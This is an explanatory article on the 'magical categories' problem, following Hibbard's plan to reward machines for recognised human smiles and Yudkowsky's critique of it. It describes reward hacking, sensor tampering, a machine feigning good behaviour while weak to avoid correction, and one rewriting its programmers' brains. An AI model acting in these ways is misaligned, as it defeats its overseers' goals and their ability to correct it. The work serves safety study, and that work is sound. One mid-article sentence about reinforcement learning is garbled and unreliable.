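# Magical categories: why a machine trained to produce human smiles may satisfy its goal in ways nobody intended

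## 2001 to 2005: a proposal to reward machines for human happiness

The problem of magical categories concerns machines that learn their goals from examples. If people train a machine on pictures of smiling faces and then reward it for producing more of what it has learned to recognise, it may produce something that fits the pictures but that nobody wanted. The problem raises the questions of how far examples can determine what such a machine pursues, and what else is needed for its success to benefit anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), named the problem in 2008. He used the term "magical category" for a simple word, such as "smile" or "happiness", that its user expects to convey everything he wants from the machine.

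Yudkowsky's example was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. After the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a keynote on intelligent machines at the Siggraph graphics conference in 2000, Hibbard took up the subject in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a three-page column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about thirty years, while Hibbard allowed about a hundred. He thought that once such machines existed, they would help engineer themselves and soon surpass human intelligence. The column condensed a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), which Springer published as *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002).

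In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard noted that a person can know about 200 other people well, whereas a machine running on the internet's servers might know billions. He warned that it could take in the dealings of whole populations in a single thought, and so manipulate society in ways no human could follow. He concluded that everything depended on what such a machine was trying to achieve.

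### The two steps of 2001

The design begins with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire what these machines learn into more complex machines as "innate emotional values", so that human happiness reinforces a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. Hibbard called the resulting motive love, and wanted it to be unconditional and cover everyone.

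The simple machines learn a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "happy face" and "unhappy face". People label pictures instead of writing down what a happy face looks like, and a learning procedure adjusts the program until its answers match nearly all of the labels. Computer scientists call this supervised learning. The finished program will classify any picture, including kinds that its trainers never thought to label. Hibbard (2006) explained in *Two draft papers*, an email exchange with Yudkowsky, that by "supervised" he had meant only that the reinforcement comes from outside trainers, and that he had no particular kind of neural network in mind.

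A more intelligent machine would use the classifier through reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many trials learns to favour the actions that bring more of it. Its designers can compute the reward however they like, such as from the score of a game, a company's profits, or the expression on a person's face. The framework appealed to Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, because it separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, so designers can set the motives and let the machine learn the means.

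If *x* is the input from the machine's camera and microphone, and *f* is the trained classifier, then the machine's reward is *f(x)*. Human happiness does not appear in that expression, and it affects the machine only through whatever connection exists between how people feel and the value of *f(x)*.

Hibbard proposed that the machine also learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors use learning programs to predict the prices of securities, rather than react only to the faces in front of it. These predictions would serve as rewards too, along with predicted measures of the quality of life such as health and wealth. Prediction also helps with the credit assignment problem, which every reinforcement learner faces. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, with many other actions in between, and the learner has to work out which action to credit. Hibbard's answer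 was a simulation model, an internal model of causes and effects in which the machine can try out an action and follow its consequences without waiting for them to happen.

In the paper on emotions and laws, Hibbard wrote that recognising human happiness "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a thread on the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard (2003) wrote that current or near-future technology could do it. When Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation on that list to name one enforceable rule, Hibbard (2003) drafted one that would have made his design a legal requirement. It covered any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations a second (he guessed 10<sup>15</sup> for *N*). Such a machine would have to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, and an algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour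 would have to read that value from faces, voices and body language. He expected that professionals would need to rework the text.

The word "only" in that draft is important because Hibbard thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. People could not follow its thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs. He was hesitant even about a machine that wants human company, and suggested instead one that benefits when people want to be with it, since it would try to be attractive and would not force itself on anyone. He did accept interests that come from serving people, such as improving the accuracy of the machine's own simulations, because he thought these would stay subordinate to human interests.

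### Why emotions and not laws

The familiar alternative was a set of rules. The best-known ones appeared in a 1942 science fiction story by Isaac Asimov: a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, it must obey people unless an order would break the first rule, and it must protect its own existence as long as this doesn't break the other two.

Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, so someone has to judge how they apply. Letting the machines judge their own cases would remove the safeguard, and if people judged them, the cases would be too many and too complex for them to handle. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also pointed to expert systems, programs in his own field that act on a fixed list of hand-written rules. They had not produced intelligent behaviour, because the world is too complicated for any fixed list, and he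 saw no reason why a fixed list should do better at producing good behaviour. Judges also have to learn legal judgement. If learning requires values to reinforce it, the values come before the laws, and a designer who cares about safety should start with the values.

In the 2003 thread he added an argument based on the order in which a mind learns things. A rule consists of words, which mean nothing to a machine until it has connected them with experience. He wrote that nobody can reason intelligently about horses without some link between the word and the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. AI researchers call this the grounding problem. A machine can make those connections only through a great deal of learning, but a reinforcement learner needs a reward from the start. Its original value therefore has to be something a sensor can detect, such as a happy face or voice, rather than a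 sentence like "be good to people".

I find no easy way round this for anyone who accepts reinforcement learning as the basis of intelligence would be one way to take it, and

Yudkowsky, who rejected that basis, was free to interpret it differently. The argument has a drawback even for those who accept it, because a value simple enough for a sensor to detect is first a value about what the sensor detects.

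Hibbard also had a political reason. Democracy trusts people to judge their own interests, and he wanted machines to do the same. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) considered a complex formula for human well-being but preferred to let each person express their well-being through their own happiness, because he thought this measure best respected freedom.

The argument against laws also applies to the design Hibbard proposed instead. A hard-wired classifier is a fixed rule too, although nobody wrote it or can read it through. A machine clever enough to find loopholes in the wording of Asimov's laws could presumably find pictures that the classifier scores highly but that show nothing anyone would call happiness. Hibbard did not put the point that way, but he gave up the fixed classifier three years later.

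### 2004: a definition that keeps learning

*Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard's paper for a 2004 symposium, described a mind as a set of learning processes that feed one another, each with its own reward. One group of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. Another learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the recognising processes define it at the time. Hibbard compared this with how people care about the expressions of others and never stop learning to read them.

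He wanted to prevent the definition from going out of date, because the world was changing and intelligent machines would change it faster. By 2005 he was considering that people might alter their bodies by biological means or with prosthetic machinery, and that a classifier frozen years earlier might fail to recognise them. In the 2006 exchange he imagined a hard-wired machine working out that people would be happier in other physical forms, then rebuilding itself to keep recognising them. If that was the likely outcome, he reasoned, designers should build in continued learning from the start. He now repudiated the hard-wiring, and said he would intervene if anyone set out to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

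Continued learning is an improvement in one respect, because people can correct the machine about cases that no one foresaw when the first pictures were marked. But the machine counts agreement only from those it already recognises as people. If it mistakes something else for a person, and that thing gives signs of agreement, those signs help determine what the machine recognises as a person next. The machine also has to detect agreement through a sensor, just as it does happiness. Yudkowsky made this objection in the 2006 exchange, using the image of tiny speakers chirping their approval, and he saw no important difference between the two designs.

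### Adding up the happiness of many people

Even if the machine reads every face correctly, it must still combine several billion readings into one reward. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, asked only for "some formula" to do this, and most of his later safeguards are conditions on that formula.

Hibbard had seen the main problem in 2001: a machine that maximises average happiness scores higher when unhappy people die. Suppose three people score 8, 6 and −5 on an invented scale from −10 to 10, for an average of 3. If the third dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 7. Hibbard's remedy, from 2004 on, was to keep counting the dead at the lowest possible value. The third person's death then lowers the average to about 1.3, so the machine scores higher by keeping that person alive.

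If the scores are added instead of averaged, the machine can do well by increasing the number of people. The three people total 9, and ten more people at a barely contented 1 each would bring the total to 19. In 2006 Hibbard asked for a formula, "such as by averaging", that gives the machine no motive simply to raise or lower the number of people. With the dead still counted, averaging no longer rewards killing. But as long as people are mortal, every birth eventually adds another score of −10, so a machine that looks far ahead might prefer fewer births.

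Hibbard proposed giving unhappiness extra weight so that the machine would not focus on people who are already doing well. Lifting someone from 6 to 9 gains three points, and lifting someone from −5 to −3 gains two. If negative scores count double, the second change is worth four points, so the machine helps the person who is worse off. Hibbard modeled this on a mother who gives most of her energy to the children who need it most.

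In 2005 Hibbard borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people ignorant of their own place in society would choose to make the worst off as well off as possible. Machines should therefore try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people, which would stop a majority from getting its way by oppressing a minority. Hibbard noticed that a machine might then spend all its effort on a few inconsolable people, and said that designers should avoid this. The rule that counts the dead as maximally unhappy makes the problem worse, because the dead are then the least happy people and nothing the machine does can raise their score. Taken literally, Rawls's principle would give the machine no reason to prefer one action to another. The principle would need some exception for the dead, and Hibbard left such details to a political process.

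As another safeguard, Hibbard wanted machines to give heavy weight to the long term so that they wouldn't favor immediate pleasure, and he defined the target as lasting satisfaction with life. Reinforcement learners usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by *γ<sup>k</sup>*, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a drug adds 5 points of happiness now and subtracts 1 point at each of the next twenty steps. Its net value is about 4 points with *γ* at 0.5, but about −13 with *γ* at 0.99. A drug that kept people smiling for life would still score well because it causes no later misery to count, unless the machine's measure of satisfaction included more than a long run of smiles.

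Two smaller precautions concern the machine's development. It should add computing power only when its model predicts a net gain in human happiness, so that it does not take resources from people merely to improve its predictions. According to Hibbard (2003), its teachers should be well-adjusted people who are publicly monitored and screened as people who control major weapons are.

### From a feeling to an action

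In the 2001 design, a person's happiness has to pass through several stages before it affects anything the machine does:

**happiness → expression → camera image → classifier output → reward → action**

Someone feels happy and smiles. A camera turns the smile into an array of numbers, the classifier turns the array into a score, a formula combines that score with everyone else's into a reward, and the machine learns to do whatever raises the reward. Other sensors record voices and gestures, which are processed the same way. The safeguards about the dead, averages and unhappiness affect how the formula turns scores into a reward, and the weight on the long term affects how the reward shapes the machine's actions. None of them checks whether the scores are accurate. Hibbard's critics were concerned about three earlier points where a high score can fail to reflect a person's happiness.

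A smile is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for happiness, because people also smile out of politeness, from nerves or because someone has told them to. The machine may recognise every smile correctly and still fill the world with smiling, miserable people. The training pictures can have the same problem. The blog essay *The emptiness at the heart of emotion recognition* raises the practical question of how anyone can guarantee that the person in a picture marked "happy" was happy. The psychologist Paul Ekman hypothesised that a mood activates specific facial muscles. If that is true, the lack of a guarantee hardly matters, because a picture of those muscles contains what the learner needs. Otherwise, the labels record expressions rather than feelings.

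In *sensor tampering*, the machine raises the reading by acting on the sensor or on what reaches it. It might hold a photograph of a smiling crowd in front of the lens or feed a recording into the cable, so nobody needs to be smiling. Hibbard later redesigned his machines with this kind of failure in mind.

In a *wrong category* failure, the camera works and the machine does not tamper with it, but the classifier gives a high score to something that is not a smiling person. The classifier has learned a rule that matches human judgment on the labelled examples but differs from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky later illustrated this failure with the image of a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces.

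| Case | Is someone happy? | Is someone smiling? | Does the image show a smiling person? | Is the score high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Poor proxy: smiles to order | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensor tampering: a recording in the cable | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong category: smiling mannequins | no | no | no | yes |

The reward is the same in every row, so the machine has no reason to prefer the first. A better classifier working from the same images would reject the mannequins, but it could not rule out the recording, which may produce exactly the same image data as a real scene, or the forced smiles, which are real smiles.

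Early versions of the objection did not distinguish between these cases. In May 2003 Yudkowsky replied to the draft regulation that an imaginary drug, "euphoride", would satisfy it, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The mannequins are an example of the wrong category. The drug comes closer to a poor proxy, although drugged people may feel as good as they look. If they do, the objection is that nobody meant only pleasure by happiness. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and addiction. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that it had never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

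The reply works best against the example of the drug, where knowing what makes lives go well over many years is relevant. It works against the example of the doll only if the machine's learned category already excludes dolls, as a husband's does. Hibbard thought this was a safe assumption. In 2005 he called it absurd to suppose that people could recognise humans and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can recognise a difference without its reward depending on it, and that the labelled pictures show the correct label only for the cases they contain.

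## 2006 to 2008: the argument that labelled pictures do not fix the goal

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. In the chapter, he quotes Hibbard's 2001 column and asks what a machine built on its plan would do once it was far more intelligent than its makers. In August 2008 he explained the reasoning at greater length and named the error in a blog post, *Magical Categories*.

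In the chapter, Yudkowsky (2007) separated philosophical failures from technical ones. An example of a philosophical failure is a programmer building a machine to bring about communism because he sincerely expects communism to make people happy. The machine does what he meant it to do, but the result is bad. In a technical failure, the code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what the programmer believes it does, even if his aim is excellent. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's machine as his example of a technical failure. His criticism concerns whether training on faces would give a machine the aim of making people happy, and it applies even if that aim is a good one.

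Yudkowsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but the chapter and the post together support this reconstruction:

1. People train the machine's classifier on a finite set of labelled examples, all of which come from the world as it is while the machine is weak.
2. Many different rules give the right answer on every one of those examples and different answers elsewhere.
3. Which of these rules the machine acquires depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit. The examples cannot settle it.
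4. The machine's reward follows the rule it has acquired, whatever its trainers had in mind.
5. A machine far more capable than its trainers can bring about situations unlike any of the examples, including situations in which the rules give different answers.
6. It will bring about whichever situations earn the most reward for the resources it has.

Therefore, good behaviour during training does not guarantee that the powerful machine will pursue what its trainers wanted. It will do so only if its rule matches theirs in situations that nobody showed it.

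Labelled pictures don't guarantee that the machine will learn the intended goal, but this is a weaker claim than saying it will make smiley faces. The chapter says that a superintelligent machine "may be able to" satisfy its classifier by covering the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The post recalls the chapter as saying that Hibbard's machine ends up doing so. The stronger claim requires a reason to think that the machine will probably acquire one of the bad rules, and the number of rules can seem like such a reason.

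### Counting the rules

A very small camera, with a grid of three by three pixels that are each black or white, can produce 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 different images. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that classifies every possible input as yes or no, so there are 2<sup>512</sup> concepts for this camera, or roughly 10<sup>154</sup>. Each labelled image rules out the half of the remaining concepts that classify it the other way. Labelling ten different images therefore still leaves 2<sup>502</sup> concepts, or about 10<sup>151</sup>.

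For each of the 502 unlabelled images, exactly half of the surviving concepts include it and half exclude it. Even after 511 labels, two concepts remain, and they differ on the last image. A learner that treated every concept as equally likely would therefore learn nothing from its examples about images it had not already seen.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counted the possible concepts for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of concepts is 2 raised to that number, or 2<sup>2<sup>65,536</sup></sup>. LessWrong's glossary entry *Superexponential conceptspace* generalizes this to *n* yes-or-no properties, which allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> descriptions and 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> concepts. A million labelled photographs would reduce the exponent 2<sup>65,536</sup>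 by only a million, which changes just its last few digits. A learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image.

This count puts premise 2 beyond reasonable dispute, but it does not show that a trained machine will go wrong. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could learn to recognise anything, yet people and machines do. Nearly all of the 2<sup>512</sup> concepts on the small grid are patternless lists of images that no practical learner would arrive at.

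### Why learners succeed anyway

Yudkowsky had made the same point six months earlier in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), which adapts an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. In the example, a program learns which days are good for tennis. The sky has three possible states, and temperature, humidity and wind have two each, so there are 24 kinds of day and 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible concepts, each a different way of sorting those days into good and bad. If the program considers only rules that fix some attributes and leave the others open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", there are 108 concepts, plus one that rejects every day.

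A fifth attribute, the temperature of the water, doubles the kinds of day to 48 but raises the number of rules only to 325. If each new example eliminates about half of the remaining rules, nine examples are enough, since 2<sup>9</sup> is 512. But this program can't learn "Play when it is sunny or warm", however many examples it gets, because that rule is not among the 325. Yudkowsky concluded that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because a learner rules out far more concepts in advance than it does from evidence.

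Learning theorists have turned the same observation into a guarantee. UW-Madison's *Introduction to Learning Theory Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, traces the framework of "probably approximately correct" learning to a 1984 paper by Valiant. Let *H* be the set of rules that the learner can consider and |*H*| the number of them. Let ε be the error rate that its users will tolerate, and δ the risk they will accept of getting a worse one. For a learner that fits all *m* of its examples, IISc's *Lecture-06*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the sufficient condition

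**m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))**

With about a million rules (|*H*| = 2<sup>20</sup>) and both ε and δ at 0.01, the right-hand side is 100 × (13.86 + 4.61), or about 1,850 examples.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than 1 per cent of cases. The chance that a bad rule gets one random example right is below 0.99, and the chance that it gets 1,850 independent examples right is below 0.99<sup>1,850</sup>, or about 8 in a billion. Even if all one million rules were bad, the chance of any of them fitting every example would be under 1 per cent. A rule that has fitted every example therefore very probably errs on at most 1 per cent of cases.

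The formula does not include the size of the image, so with a million candidate rules, 1,850 photographs are enough for either the 256-pixel camera or the three-pixel one. If *H* contains all 2<sup>512</sup> concepts on the small grid, the formula gives about 36,000 examples for a camera that can only show 512 images. The theory therefore supports Yudkowsky's point about learners without a bias, but his enormous numbers are irrelevant to learners with a strong one.

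The guarantee rests on two assumptions, which later notes from IISc make explicit. The first is that the correct rule belongs to *H*. A program that can only represent patterns of curves and shading will never learn "a person who is smiling", just as the tennis program never learns "sunny or warm". The second is that the examples and the later cases come from the same source. The error rate ε is a share of the cases from that source, so it doesn't apply to cases from anywhere else.

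Hibbard's machine would break the assumption that its images keep coming from the same source, because its actions can change what it sees. Suppose that one photograph in 100,000 from the training source shows a drawn smiley face, and that the machine's rule wrongly accepts all such drawings but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is then a thousandth of the 1 per cent that its users tolerate. A set of 1,850 training photographs has a better than 98 per cent chance of containing no such drawing, so the training would probably give no sign of the fault. The mistake hardly matters while the source stays the same, because it is as rare as the drawings. But a machine that earns reward from drawings, and can produce them more easily than it can make people content, can fill the camera's view with them. Its classifier is then wrong about everything it sees, which does not contradict the theorem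 because the source has changed.

Yudkowsky wrote that after even the slightest change of context there is "no statistical guarantee from past success to future success". He illustrated this with an often-told story about a network that was meant to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy weather. Even without this guarantee, many classifiers keep working when conditions change somewhat. Whether one does depends on which rule its bias led it to learn.

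### Which rules a real learner prefers

Nobody writes down a list of candidate rules for a neural network. A network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings, for which the formula gives about 2.2 billion examples. Networks of that size often do well with far fewer. Something about their design and training must therefore favour some settings over others, and the formula does not account for this because it only counts the settings. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it means the trainers rely on a preference they did not choose and may not be able to describe.

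Computer scientists often suppose that a good learner prefers simple rules. That preference could make things worse in Yudkowsky's example, since a rule about the shape of a mouth seems much simpler than one about people and their feelings. *Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?* (2012), a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the mouth rule is simpler for a learner starting from nothing, but points out that simplicity depends on what the learner already knows. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, *K(x)*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*. For a learner that already has *y*, the complexity of *x* is *K(x + y) − K(y)*, the extra length that *x* adds.

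Invented figures show the difference this makes. If a rule about mouth shapes takes 5,000 bits to describe from scratch, and "expression of a happy person" takes a million, nearly all of them to describe what a person is, a learner that has only the labelled pictures will prefer the mouth shapes. If the learner has first had to compress a large library of photographs, letters and historical records, it probably already has a description of people, because one would shorten that library a great deal. The rule about happy people might then take only another 2,000 bits, and a preference for simplicity would favour it.

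The post sketches this idea but does not prove it. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so a real system would need an approximation, and the post does not explain how a machine would get from sorting data to choosing actions. A commenter added that human categories reflect what people find useful as well as what is simple, and that someone must still pick the right category from those the machine has formed. The post still seriously weakens the stronger claim about smiley faces, because it describes a bias that would favour the intended rule.

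*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shape AI systems, draws on a theory of Bayesian learning which predicts that a learner will in some cases prefer a simpler, less accurate model to a more complex, accurate one. Because human values are complex, the paper argues that many sets of training data may lead AI systems to learn simplistic and dangerous alternatives to them. The prediction is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this would happen to a machine trained on smiles.

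### Smiles, frowns, cats and molecular faces

Yudkowsky illustrated the choice between rules with two small datasets. The machine trains on eleven labelled items: three smiles marked positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car marked negative. After becoming superintelligent, it encounters eleven unlabelled items, including two molecular smiley faces and two "nanofactories", machines that build things atom by atom. There are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, ways to label the new items, all consistent with the old labels, and Yudkowsky wrote out two of them.

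| Items | Label in training | "A person smiling" | "A smile shape, in any material" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | + | + | + |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | − | − | − |
| A fourth smile | none | + | + |
| Two more frowns, two more cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | none | − | − |
| Two molecular smiley faces | none | − | + |

His lists contain only the items, and the names of the rules are explanations added to them. The machine's labelling depends on how it generalises, but it is correct only if it matches what the trainers want. Someone who wanted to detect smile shapes in order to sort artworks could have supplied the same eleven examples with the same labels, and for that person the right-hand column would be correct.

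The June 2006 exchange with Hibbard used an earlier version of the datasets, with dogs where the later one has frowns. Its negative examples were all animals and vehicles, so the rule "any human face" would have fitted the data perfectly. The frowns eliminate that rule, so well-chosen negative examples help. One could also add smiley faces marked as negative, but Yudkowsky answers that this deals only with cases someone has thought of. He mentions a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face, and a tiny program whose happiness counter stands at a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). People would reject both immediately, but they would have to imagine them before they could label them.

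### Telling pictures apart and classifying them

Hibbard had protested that a superintelligence would not fail at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky replied that the word "discrimination" covers two abilities. To tell two pictures apart, a program only has to compare their pixels and find one that differs. To classify a picture as a smile, it also needs a rule that the picture doesn't contain. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 bits, and there is no 65,537th bit that marks it as a positive example.

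A superintelligence could therefore know every difference between a molecular smiley face and a smiling woman and still give both a high score. Hibbard agreed in the exchange that "classify in the same way humans do" was the better wording, but he held that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus.

In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky claimed that a network the size of a galaxy, given the same pictures of tanks, would have produced exactly the same result. His argument does not support a claim this strong, because a larger network may have a different bias and learn a different rule. It does show that size alone does not ensure that a network learns the intended rule.

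Some new cases are harder than the smiley faces because people have not made up their minds about them. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to withdraw her feeding tube. A machine might learn the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece, where nobody survived for years with most of the brain's function gone. The people labelling the pictures would never have to consider whether someone is still alive if only the body keeps breathing, so that question would not affect the labels. Yudkowsky concluded that a learner could not recover the answer from the labels, however well it reasoned.

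Hibbard's position is harder to defend in the Schiavo case than in the case of the molecular smiley face. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, so a machine that learned the human consensus would get it right, but there was no consensus about Schiavo to learn. Yudkowsky's claim that the information is absent holds for labelled pictures, but not for everything the Greeks left behind. Their plays and philosophical works discuss what makes a life worth living, so a machine that read them would have some evidence about how their authors might have approached the Schiavo case, though hardly enough to settle it.

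### The errors Yudkowsky charged Hibbard with

Yudkowsky thought the proposal seemed safe to Hibbard because of two mistakes people make when they imagine other minds. One is to underestimate the complexity of concepts that people form to serve something they value. When directing a superintelligence, where to draw the boundary of "smile" depends on many values and, in unfamiliar cases, on new moral reasoning. People draw this boundary without conscious effort, so they notice only that a molecular smiley face is obviously not a smile. They then expect a few examples to convey what seems to them a simple idea.

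The other mistake, which Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic optimism, is to expect a machine to choose plans that rank high by human preferences. People search for plans that way, but a machine ranks plans by its own reward, and covering the galaxy with smiley faces may rank very high by that measure. The plan ranks so low by Hibbard's preferences that it seems stupid to him, and he infers that an intelligent machine would not carry it out.

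This diagnosis is conjecture about Hibbard's state of mind, and whether his arguments are sound doesn't depend on what led him to them. The diagnosis is more useful as a warning to designers, because it explains why a category seeming clear to them is poor evidence that a machine has learned it.

Yudkowsky compared relying on a magical category to training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. The comparison is weaker now, because the strongest chess programs use trained networks to judge positions, though they combine them with a search through possible moves. He thought the difficulty was communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good" when no set of examples covers them. He also thought that beginners mistook the task for forcing a reluctant machine to obey.

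In the chapter, Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a clever machine would know what its programmers meant. He answered that the machine is the code, so there is no separate machine to check the code for mistakes. The programmers could try to write a program whose goal is to do what they intend, which programmers jokingly call a "Do What I Mean" instruction, but they would have to write that program correctly too. If it measured success by how satisfied the programmers were with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied, though he did not claim that this was inevitable. He claimed only that writing such an instruction was a hard technical problem, which Hibbard's proposal never mentioned.

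### A perfect smile detector

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that labelled pictures do teach the machine a category that covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it does useful work and its programmers smile. Once it has its own molecular manufacturing, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The classifier is correct at every stage, because the faces are human and smiling.

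This is the poor proxy failure, and it does not depend on the premises about competing rules. Better training pictures, a better bias or a perfect grasp of the human consensus about smiles would not prevent it. It arises only if the machine is rewarded for the expression. If the reward were for happiness itself, with smiles only as evidence, a smile that the machine had wired in place would not count as evidence, because the machine had caused it. Hibbard wanted the reward to be for happiness, and he asked for models of what makes each person happy over the long term. But in the 2001 design the classifier's output is the reward, so those models would learn to predict expressions.

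A machine may learn the wrong category, or the right category of the wrong thing. In both cases, pleasing people is the best strategy while the machine is weak, so its good behaviour during development doesn't reveal the error, and the programmers see no reason to correct it. Yudkowsky's email describes how this affects a machine that learns from feedback. Before the machine can make molecular smiley faces, nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can make them, their vast number far outweighs the programmers' frowns.

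A commenter on the post thought this account understated the problem. A machine that gets a hundred smiles a day from its programmers collects 365,000 in ten years, and a machine that manufactures a billion a day passes that total in about half a minute. The commenter reasoned that if the weak machine understood this, it would care very little about the programmers' smiles for their own sake. It would behave well almost entirely to keep them from finding out what it would do later. This argument assumes that the machine can foresee its own future and its programmers' reactions, while Yudkowsky's assumes only that it has no better way of getting smiles.

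Both versions assume that the machine passes quickly from weakness to overwhelming power. If its abilities grew slowly, it would at some stage be able to hold up a drawing or pester people to smile but not to resist correction. Its programmers might learn a good deal from that, but only if they noticed the failure and understood the reason. The chapter argues that the change could be sudden. Yudkowsky compared a machine that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction would die out or grow depending on whether each splitting atom led on average to slightly less or slightly more than one further split. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 others, the process stops after about 1,700 on average, and if it leads to 1.0006, it can continue indefinitely. The comparison shows that a small change in a cause can have a very large effect, but it is not evidence about which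 figure would apply to a real machine.

### The objection to the two-layer design

In Hibbard's 2004 design, human agreement shaped the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness under that definition shaped its behaviour. Yudkowsky argued that even if this worked, the machine would mass-produce things that resembled, by its own standards, programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. He chose hydrogen as the example because it is easy to make. In his scenario, the machine first produces easy-to-make sources of apparent agreement, which train it to recognise hydrogen atoms as happy people. It then receives an enormous reward for making hydrogen.

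Whether the machine would have any reason to do this depends on how it judges its plans, which Yudkowsky's short objection does not specify. If it uses the definition of happiness it holds today, a future full of hydrogen is worth nothing to it, and it has no motive to corrupt the definition. If it uses the reward it will actually receive, changing the definition to something easy to satisfy is one of the best plans available. Hibbard's behaviour-learning processes are rewarded according to whatever definition is in force at the time, and an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to increase the rewards it will receive. On that reading the objection succeeds, and the feature that Hibbard added to keep the definition up to date also gives the machine an opportunity to change it.

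## The tank story, its doubtful origin, and recorded cases of the same failure

Yudkowsky's main illustration of a learner acquiring the wrong rule was a story about tanks, which he told in both the 2008 chapter and *Magical Categories*. In the story, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set and hold the rest back. The network classifies all 100 held-back photographs correctly. The researchers hand it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that in its own tests the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

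The held-back photographs matter because a network can fit its training pictures by memorising each one. Such a network would have to guess about new pictures, and its chance of guessing 100 in a row correctly is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The researchers' test therefore showed that the network had learned something general, but not what it had learned, because the held-back photographs had the same pattern of weather as the others. The network would also have been right about further photographs taken in the same way.

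### Where the story came from

Yudkowsky wrote that he had seen several versions of the story, had never found an original source, and did not know whether it was true. The essayist Gwern Branwen looked for one and published what he found as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

Branwen found that almost every detail changes from one telling to the next. The tanks are American, Russian or plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows or the quality of the photography. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a version in 1992 in which the tanks were photographed in sunny weather and the empty woods under clouds. One man remembered a version about pigeons that he heard in 1984. Branwen points out that the versions also describe different faults. In some, the network fails on the first new photographs it is given, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. In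 Yudkowsky's, it passes that test but fails on photographs from another source.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories of this kind in a 2011 recording. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early type of neural network, on musical scores to distinguish Bach chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to tell the two groups apart, and the friend checked and agreed. In Minsky's version of the tank story, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was darker. Minsky had examined the chorales himself, but he said only that the tank work took place at an American research institution, without giving a name or a date.

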